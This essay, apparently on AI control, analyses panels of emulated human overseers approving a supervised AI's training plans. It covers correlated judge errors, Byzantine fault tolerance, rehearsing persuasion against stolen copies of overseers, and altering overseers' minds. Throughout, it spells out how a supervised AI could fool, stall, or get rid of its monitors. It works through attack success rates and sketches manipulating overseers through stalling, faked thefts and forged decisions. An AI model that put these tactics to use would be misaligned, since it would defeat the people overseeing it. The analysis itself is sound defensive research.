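The same reasoning applies to overseers. Suppose nine out of ten bad plans fool nobody, and the tenth fools 10 per cent of possible overseers. The average failure rate is still 1 per cent. A panel of three has a 2.8 per cent chance of a wrong majority on that tenth plan, so it fails on 0.28 per cent of bad plans overall. That is more than nine times the rate if the overseers failed independently, even though they share no software and never communicate.

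In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs can make a system worse. If a plan would fool 60 per cent of possible overseers, a single overseer approves it 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote raises that to 65 per cent with three overseers and 68 per cent with five, and a very large panel would almost certainly approve the plan. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases might be highly unlikely, but their model assumes that inputs arrive at random. A supervised AI writes its own plans and explanations, so it could search for ones that would fool most overseers, and a bigger panel would be more likely to approve those.

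It would be hard to show by testing that a panel's overseers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Even to be 95 per cent confident that a panel wrongly approves fewer than 0.03 per cent of bad plans, a company would have to test it on about 10,000 bad plans without a single wrong approval. The test plans would also have to be as deceptive as the real ones.

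### Correlated errors among language models

The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Developers also use panels of language models to judge the work of other models, which is closer to what a panel of overseers would do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

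One way to summarise the problem is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, the usual estimate is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

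Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, tested by Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, tested by Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
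| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven of the models tested by Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to the six leading models doubled the number of effective votes, because strong and weak models tend to make different mistakes. But the three leading models were the most accurate panel on this test, so the number of effective votes is a poor guide to which panel to choose.

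Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two panels of models can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail at once. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, so no voting rule could have found the right answer to those. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. This evidence is thin, since it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests a common cause of failure that pairwise correlations don't capture.

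Majority voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

People's errors may be more independent than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models forecasting events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This is encouraging for emulations of different people, but Kohli's comparison probably overstates human independence because it treats the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer. It therefore misses the mistakes that most people share, which are the ones a supervised AI would have reason to exploit.

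### Agreement when some members are traitors

A corrupted overseer could vote wrongly and also tell different colleagues different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in 1982, using a story about Byzantine generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

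Three generals can't guarantee this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant has reasoned the same way and retreated.

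With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows. If one lieutenant lies, the two true orders outvote the false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors.

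In the training run, the supervised AI is like the commander, because it could send each overseer a different version of its plan. If it also controlled one overseer's computer, there would be two traitors, so the group would need seven members, made up of the AI and six overseers.

Digital signatures make the problem much easier. If the AI has to sign its plan, overseers can forward the signed copy, and a corrupted overseer can't alter it without invalidating the signature. Two different signed plans for the same stage would expose the AI. The uncorrupted overseers can then agree no matter how many others are corrupted, as long as nobody can forge their signatures and messages arrive within a known time. If an attacker can delay messages unpredictably, the group again needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f corrupted ones, because nobody can tell a slow overseer from a corrupted one.

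With a trusted vote counter, the overseers no longer have to agree among themselves, and 2f + 1 overseers are enough to outvote f traitors among them. Each overseer sends the counter one signed vote, which includes a hash of the plan so that the counter can check that everyone read the same version.

These results show how many corrupted members a group can tolerate, but they don't estimate how many a single attack might corrupt. No voting procedure will help if one flaw allows every overseer to be corrupted.

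### Choosing the members

A panel's resistance to an attack depends on what its members have in common.

| Panel | A flaw in one hardware design or simulator | A persuasive but misleading message |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one person on identical systems | Could corrupt every member | Would probably fool them all |
| Copies of one person on different systems | Should leave most members sound | Would probably fool them all |
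| Different people on identical systems | Could corrupt every member | May fail to fool some of them |
| Different people on different systems | Should leave most members sound | May fail to fool some of them |

Copies of one person are the easiest overseers to make, since they need only one scan. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes majority voting to correct copies whose values have changed, but an argument that would have fooled the original will probably fool most of the copies too. Copies may become somewhat less alike as they have different experiences. Hossain and colleagues found a faint parallel in two judges they trained from the same model with different random numbers. The pair's errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

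Different people are a better choice, but recruiting them from different places may not be enough. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the shared failures all involved programs from both universities, and one programmer with over ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had no such experience. A company could instead test many candidates on the same deceptive plans and choose a group in which at least one member usually objects. Following Chen, it should measure how often the whole group is fooled, as well as how often each pair is.

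Using different simulators helps only if the supervised AI didn't write them all. The scanning equipment and the software that fits the brain parameters could also introduce a shared fault.

The panel might include reviewers that aren't emulations, such as people working at their own speed, an older language model, or a simple statistical check on the test scores. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel somewhat supports this. An argument that works on a human mind would have no effect on a program that only checks whether the scores are suspiciously regular.

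The overseers should probably vote before they discuss a plan. Discussion lets someone who has spotted a flaw warn the others, but it also lets someone who has been deceived persuade them. If the first votes are sealed and recorded, investigators can see who changed their mind and when. Overseers could also question the AI separately and then check its signed answers for contradictions.

### Counting votes and handling disagreement

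Eckhardt and Lee assumed a perfect vote counter. A real one would be an attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it could ignore the overseers. The company could avoid a central counter by making every training machine check the overseers' signatures. It could also split the approval key between the overseers, so that producing a valid signature required enough of them to cooperate. Either way, a program on the training machines must still stop them from running without approval. That program could be short enough for people to verify formally.

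Overseers on different simulators will also disagree even without tampering. In an earlier study that used Knight and Leveson's anti-missile problem, rounding differences made correct programs appear to fail. Because brain simulations are probably chaotic, the company could compare only the overseers' verdicts.

Those verdicts will differ too, because sensible people disagree. If each of four overseers independently refuses 10 per cent of good plans out of caution, all four will approve a good plan only 66 per cent of the time, but at least three will approve it 95 per cent of the time. One dissenting vote is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The company could learn more by replaying the dissenter's review from a snapshot on a separate machine with the same software. If the verdict changed, the company would have reason to investigate the original machine.

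If a tenth of failures have a common cause, requiring all four overseers to approve gives little more protection than requiring three. An attacker that already controls one overseer has about a 0.12 per cent chance of fooling two of the other three, which is enough under a three-vote rule. Its chance of fooling all three, as a unanimous rule requires, is about 0.10 per cent.

Unanimity would also delay training more. If a model goes through fifty training stages and people take two days to settle each dispute, four cautious overseers would delay training by about 34 days under a unanimous rule and about five under a three-vote rule. Requiring three votes out of four therefore looks better, unless the company expects an attacker to control several hosts.

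The company must also decide what happens if an overseer doesn't answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A training run can stop safely in the same way, but a company racing its competitors may be tempted to require fewer approvals whenever an overseer is offline. An attacker could then get a plan approved by stalling the overseers who would have refused it, so the required number of approvals should stay fixed even if a broken machine delays training for a week.

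## Experiments on rehearsing against a copy of a mind

A panel's voting rules work best when the attacker has to guess how each overseer will react. An attacker with a stolen copy of an overseer can rehearse on it, restoring the copy from a snapshot after each attempt, and then send the real overseer only the message that worked best. The company's log would show a single ordinary review. An attacker could also get repeated attempts by rewinding the live overseer, but that would require interfering with a machine that people are guarding.

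*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can already generate many replies and choose the most persuasive, like a speaker with a team of speechwriters. Someone with a copy of the audience can measure how it responds, which speechwriters have to predict.

In the experiments closest to rehearsal so far, researchers built a model of a brain area or of people's behaviour, searched for inputs that had the desired effect on the model, and then tested those inputs on animals or people.

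### How much a stolen copy could help

The benefit of rehearsal depends on how many messages the attacker tries and how well the copy predicts the original. Suppose each message has one score for how strongly it pushes the copy towards approval and another for how strongly it pushes the real overseer. Both scores follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the attacker picks the message with the best score on the copy from n random candidates, its expected advantage on the real overseer is

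advantage = ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected distance of the best of n random draws above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and 4.9 for a million. With a correlation of 0.5, half of that carries over, so the chosen message should score about 1.6 or 2.4 standard deviations above average on the real overseer.

To turn this into a chance of success, suppose 1 per cent of random messages would get a bad plan approved. The overseer then approves the plan whenever a message scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above average.

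| Correlation between copy and original | Chance of approval, best of 1,000 | Chance of approval, best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 86% | Over 99% |

A search a thousand times larger increases the advantage by only half, so an attacker gains more from a better copy than from more trials. Trials are also slow. If the overseer needs twenty minutes to consider a message, a copy running at human speed would take two weeks to get through a thousand messages and 38 years to get through a million. To run a million trials, an attacker would need many copies, or would have to use the stolen copy to train a faster model that predicts its verdicts.

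The model could overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success. A complete copy restarted from a recent snapshot might predict the original's reactions with a correlation well above 0.5, although noise in the brain would still make the predictions imperfect. The bell curve may exaggerate what selection can achieve, because there may be no explanation good enough to change a careful overseer's judgment very much. The correlation could also be lower for the winning message than for ordinary ones, since a message can win partly because the copy reacts to it more favorably than the original would. An attacker could also improve one message step by step, using the copy's reactions as a guide, instead of drawing candidates at random.

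### Controlling neurons through a model

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tried this on V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later analysis of their recordings, three macaques looked at 640 grey-scale pictures of objects. The researchers used an image-recognition network to model how each recording site responded, then had a computer construct images that should strongly excite chosen sites. When the monkeys saw these images, the targeted sites fired more than they do for natural images. The researchers also had some success controlling whole groups of sites independently, even when the sites responded to the same part of the picture.

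In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and Tolias (2019) followed a schedule that would suit an attacker rehearsing against a copy of a mind. On the first day, they showed 5,000 natural images to each of five mice and recorded over 2,000 neurons per mouse. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses and constructed the image that should most excite each of 150 neurons. They showed these images to the same mice over the following days. The predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.68.

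They also compared the constructed images with the best of 5,000 new natural ones, cropped to the same size. In the one mouse they tested this way, 114 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the constructed image. The difference was statistically significant in favor of the constructed image for 52 neurons and in favor of the natural image for 11. This suggests that the selection model underestimates an attacker who can adjust a message gradually.

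In Baylor College of Medicine's *BRAIN Initiative to support Baylor doctors studying the neurocircuitry of depression*, Tolias called such a network an avatar of the visual system, on which "we can perform essentially unlimited experiments". Researchers can also search for images without an avatar. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, monkeys looked at every candidate image for a tenth of a second, and the firing of their neurons guided the choice of the next batch. An attacker without a copy of the overseer would similarly have to show every attempt to the real overseer, who could report it.

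A model can predict neural responses well and still be poor at controlling the neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared two networks that predicted responses to natural images almost equally well in IT, a later visual area, but differed dramatically in their ability to control the neurons there. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* notes that models trained on natural videos often predict responses to artificial images poorly, which is a likely reason for the difference. An attacker with an approximate model of the overseer might therefore choose a message that exploits the model's mistakes but has little effect on the overseer.

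A real copy would probably have fewer such mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that the visual areas of two macaques agreed closely with each other, while artificial networks diverged from them. If another animal's brain is a better guide than a network, an emulation of the same brain should be better still.

### From one group of people to another

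In the monkey and mouse experiments, the researchers had recorded the neurons they wanted to control. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tested whether control carries over to new people. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the scans to build a model, based on the language model GPT2-XL, that predicted how strongly a sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted activation and the 250 with the lowest.

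Three new people then read the chosen sentences, mixed in with the original thousand. Compared with the original sentences, activity was 85.7 per cent higher for the sentences chosen to raise it and 97.5 per cent lower for those chosen to suppress it. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.43 for all the sentences but only 0.30 for the original ones. Because people differ and scanner readings are noisy, even a perfect model would have reached only 0.62 and 0.39, respectively. The effects were smaller in another four people, who read the sentences in blocks of one type, with activity 12.9 per cent higher and 56.6 per cent lower.

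Tuckute and colleagues also tried altering sentences gradually instead of choosing existing ones. In two people, this method raised activity by 57 per cent but failed to lower it, probably because many of the altered sentences had become lists of words unlike anything in the model's training data. The visual experiments had more success with constructed inputs, so it isn't clear which method would work better on an overseer.

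These results show that a search on a model of a few brains can find sentences that affect other brains, but not that it can change anyone's mind. The most activating sentences tended to be surprising or ungrammatical, so strong activity in a reader's language areas may only mean that the reader is confused. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* deals more directly with emotion, using images constructed to activate models of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotional responses. But an effect on a model of the amygdala is much weaker evidence than an effect on a person.

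Inputs designed to mislead one kind of mind work less well on a very different kind. Researchers can make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture by changing it very slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such changes also influence people's choices, though far less than they influence machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found less evidence of transfer. Across several kinds of misleading image, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for details such as which answers people could choose from. A thief who had only a language model trained to imitate the overseer might also find that inputs developed on the model work less well on the overseer.

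### Steering choices and simulating individuals

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan studied decisions rather than brain activity. They trained one network to predict how people play simple games, trained a second to manipulate the first, and then used the second on new players. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options. The second network had to assign each option the same number of rewards but could control when they appeared. Players chose the option it was promoting about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In another game, players had to press a button for one symbol and not for another. The network changed the order of the symbols, which increased players' mistakes by roughly a quarter.

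The players were new to both networks, so the manipulation must have relied on habits that many people share. However, the manipulating network made a long series of small adjustments in a game where players had little to reason about. By contrast, a rehearsed message to an overseer has to work in one attempt, on someone who can ask for evidence.

Researchers can now use language models to simulate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them would. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That score may overstate how close the simulations come to a stolen copy of a mind, because a simulation can do well on a survey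 partly by giving answers typical of the person's age and background.

A study by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) of "digital twins", language models given a lot of information about one person, was less encouraging for a would-be attacker. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2. In the selection model, rehearsing a thousand messages against a copy this poor, which can be made without a brain scan, still raises the chance of a wrong approval from 1 to 4 per cent.

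### Persuasion without a copy

An attacker may not need a copy if ordinary persuasion works well enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

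Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

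The AI had no copy of anyone in these conversations, so its results are a baseline for an attacker with access only to messages. Its advantage over human persuaders appeared on all ten policy issues and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so the techniques seem to work on most kinds of people. A copy would add information about one person's particular weaknesses, but nobody has measured how much that would help an attacker.

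The experiments did select among persuaders, though not among messages. Before the main study, 1,154 members of the public competed in a persuasion tournament. A group selected from roughly the top tenth later moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people chosen at random. Even the selected group did worse than the AI.

It is hard to know how well these findings apply to an overseer. The participants were taking a paid survey and had little reason to check what they read, whereas an overseer has a professional duty to do so. Still, participants' suspicions that their partner was lying or making things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

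The AI's persuasive effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. That doesn't help if training restarts as soon as the overseer signs off. A company could ask for a second verdict a few days later, but the follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect fades in that time.

### Keeping copies out of an attacker's hands

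The company should encrypt every stored snapshot, because a thief can't run an encrypted copy without the key. Encryption is inexpensive, but it protects only the files. The computer normally has to decrypt the overseer's state to run it, so an attacker with software on the host might copy it then. A company that saves a snapshot every night and deletes none will have 365 after a year, and an attacker may need only one. Deleting old snapshots would reduce that risk but would also remove evidence investigators might want.

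Splitting the key prevents any one person or organisation from decrypting a snapshot alone. A well-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in the equation of a line. Suppose the key is 7 and the company chooses a random slope of 3:

y = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

Three organisations each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, which is the value of y when x is 0, in this case 7. A single organisation learns nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some line through its point. Real systems use much larger numbers, and they use curves instead of lines when they require more than two points to recover the key.

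Suppose the company needs three of five pieces to rebuild the key, and each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. An attacker then has about a 0.12 per cent chance of recovering the key, compared with 5 per cent if a single holder had all of it. But the machine that combines the pieces to restart the overseer briefly has the whole key, so splitting it gives no protection against an attacker who controls that machine.

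### Making a stolen copy less useful

A copy gets out of date as the real overseer has new experiences. Nobody knows how quickly this would reduce the correlation between them, but it may be slow for general attitudes, such as a tendency to trust confident engineers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave the same survey answers about 81 per cent of the time after two weeks, and some of the differences were probably due to carelessness rather than changes of opinion.

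The overseer's specific knowledge changes faster. The testers could send the overseer new results just before each decision, over a channel that the supervised AI can't read. The AI would then have rehearsed against a copy that didn't know those results, and an explanation that worked on the copy might contradict them. Regularly resetting the overseer to its starting snapshot would undo much of this protection, because a stolen copy of that snapshot would never go out of date.

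Choosing randomly among overseers helps if the attacker has copied only some of them. Suppose the company has ten emulations of different people and draws one to review each plan. The attacker has a copy of one, with a correlation of 0.9, and its messages transfer to the other nine with a correlation of 0.2. Under the selection model, the best of a thousand messages would succeed about one time in eight, compared with 86 per cent if the attacker knew that the copied overseer would do the review. The company has to draw the reviewer after the AI has signed its plan and explanation, because otherwise the AI could wait until the copied overseer was drawn. If the attacker has stolen copies of all ten, it can search for a message that works on most of them, and a panel of different people would have the same weakness.

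Limits on the length and speed of messages have the best experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of their AI write at human speed and keep its messages to about the length of the debaters'. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A company could impose similar limits on the supervised AI, which would give the overseer more time to check each claim. The limits would also exclude useful explanations, so the company might allow longer technical appendices and have the testers verify them first.

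Keeping messages short doesn't prevent rehearsal, because an attacker can still choose from an enormous number of fifty-word messages. It may help to have a person or a simple program reword each message before the overseer reads it. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* offers a distant analogy. It describes varied images that strongly excited the same neuron. Random alterations of the most exciting image produced only 55 per cent as much activity as those varied images, even though the alterations stayed closer to the original. Rewording might similarly weaken a message that depends on exact phrasing, but it wouldn't weaken an argument that still misleads when reworded. The varied images also suggest that blocking a message known to work isn't enough, because the attacker may find others with the same effect.

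If the company learns that somebody has stolen a usable copy of an overseer, it should remove that overseer from decisions about the supervised AI. Starting another copy of the same person won't help much, so the company needs emulations of other people ready to take over. It should also re-examine any plan the overseer approved after the earliest possible date of the theft. Since a theft may leave no trace on the real overseer, the company could also replace its overseers on a fixed schedule.

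Under a retirement rule, the attacker could also fake a theft to remove an overseer that keeps refusing its plans. The company should therefore suspend training while it investigates, and choose the replacement at random from people whose copies it has kept offline.

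## Experiments on whether an altered mind notices the change

An attacker with software on the host could alter the overseer's mind directly, whereas a rehearsed message leaves it intact. The simplest alarm would be the overseer itself, if it could tell that something was wrong with its own thinking. Nobody can test this on an emulation, but psychologists have altered the records of people's choices, neuroscientists have altered memories in mice, and AI researchers have altered the internal activity of language models and asked the models whether they noticed.

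### People who defend choices they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. People noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose.

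People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others were still describing their original choice without realising it, and praised the woman's smile when she looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions, which are closer to an overseer's work. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Before the participants read their answers, a hidden slip of paper came away from the page and reversed two of the statements. For example, someone who wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want to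 permit it.

People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of people missed at least one. At least once, 53 per cent of people argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. People with extreme opinions on a statement noticed more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than anyone else.

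The people who did notice usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Almost nobody suspected the survey. An overseer might similarly correct a reversed verdict, assume the mistake was its own, and never report it. The company should therefore investigate corrections as well as complaints.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated this effect, called choice blindness, in a variety of areas. They add that people may start to prefer the option they originally rejected, at least for a short time. A forged approval record might give an overseer a real reason to approve the next stage.

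These experiments changed what people saw, not their memories, so they resemble tampering with an overseer's files more than tampering with its brain. Editing the brain could be harder to notice, because it might remove the memory that would have exposed the change. But the participants had little at stake and chose quickly. An overseer who had spent forty hours deciding to refuse would probably remember the decision better.

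### False memories in mice

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments that altered memories directly. The researchers label the brain cells that are active while a mouse forms a memory, so that light can switch those cells on later. Switching them on is enough to make the mouse recall the memory. If something new happens at the same moment, the mouse may link it to the memory.

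Steve Ramirez and colleagues used this method to create a false memory in 2013, as *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes. They labelled cells while mice explored one place, A, then switched those cells on while giving the mice electric shocks in a different place, B. The mice came to associate the shock with A, where nothing bad had happened to them. Researchers can measure such fear because rodents freeze when they return to a place where they remember being shocked, as *Revolutions in Neuroscience* explains.

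This can also be done with older memories. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment in which researchers labelled the cells holding a memory of a place in 17-day-old mice. Mice normally lose such early memories. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers reactivated the labelled cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else, and the mice then froze in the place they had known as infants. A control group did not freeze in another place, which suggests that the mice had not become more fearful in general.

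Researchers have also created a false memory through timing alone. In an experiment described in *The future of integrative neuroscience*, the cells that stored a frightening event stayed unusually excitable for several hours. Mice that encountered a neutral stimulus during that period stored it partly in the same cells and formed a false memory. An attacker who controlled only the order of an overseer's messages might be able to use a similar effect, although nobody has shown this for anything as complex as a judgement about an AI system.

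The light experiments weaken Hanson's assumption that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulated mind. Ramirez and colleagues only had to identify which cells were active when the memory formed, not what each cell contributed to it. The simulator of an emulated brain would already have that information, so an attacker who controlled it wouldn't need to label the cells.

But a mouse can't report whether a memory seems strange. Freezing shows that the mice acted on the false memory, though a person with a similar memory might have doubted it. The researchers also combined two real experiences, a shock and a visit to place A, rather than inventing one. An overseer whose fear or trust had no explanation in its other memories might become suspicious.

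### Unawareness after brain damage

Some people paralysed on one side after a stroke insist that they can move the affected arm, a condition called anosognosia. In Anton syndrome, people blinded by damage to the visual areas of the brain maintain that they can see, and may describe surroundings that don't exist. These cases show that brain damage that takes away an ability can also prevent someone from noticing the loss. Many patients with brain damage do know what they have lost, however, and anosognosia for paralysis often fades within days or weeks.

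According to *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, the idea that people are often blind to what led to their decisions goes back to research on split-brain patients. To treat epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to one patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the snow.

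An attacker might therefore accidentally remove an overseer's ability to notice tampering while crudely editing something else. Doctors can test for paralysis by asking a patient to raise the arm, so they don't rely on the patient's own account. The company could similarly give the overseer standard tasks, such as finding a known flaw in an old training plan, and compare its performance with earlier results.

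### Injecting thoughts into language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can make a known change inside one and ask about it. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude models, made by Anthropic, as they were about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept of bread. To inject the concept, he added it to the activations h at one layer:

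h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. He had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it did, named the right concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones made the concept dominate the model's response, so it did not answer properly. Sometimes the model denied any injection in a response that showed the concept's influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported detecting nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

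The result depended heavily on the question. Lindsey also asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. The model said yes 20 per cent of the time without an injection and 42 per cent with one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected concept. An overseer who doesn't expect tampering might likewise fail to recognise it.

Other researchers have found similar abilities in open-weight models. The table's figure for Opus 4.1 counts only reports that identify the right concept, while the other figures count any report of an injection.

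| Study | Model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same | Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

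Models may detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that training a model to refuse some requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts, which would explain the last two rows. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied an injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

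Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. So an attacker who forged an overseer's decision might also be able to alter the overseer's earlier state so that the decision feels like its own.

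In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), models with 7 to 32 billion parameters also failed to notice an edited belief and defended it. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) warns that a model can present an injected memory about a user as a trait of its own.

### What the models may be detecting

A model asked whether it detects an injection might answer yes only because the injection makes it more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its apparent accuracy at detecting injections reached 97 per cent, but the same injections made it equally inclined to say that people can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models but says it may not arise in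 much larger ones. Lindsey had checked for it in Opus 4.1 and found no increase in wrong yes answers to unrelated questions.

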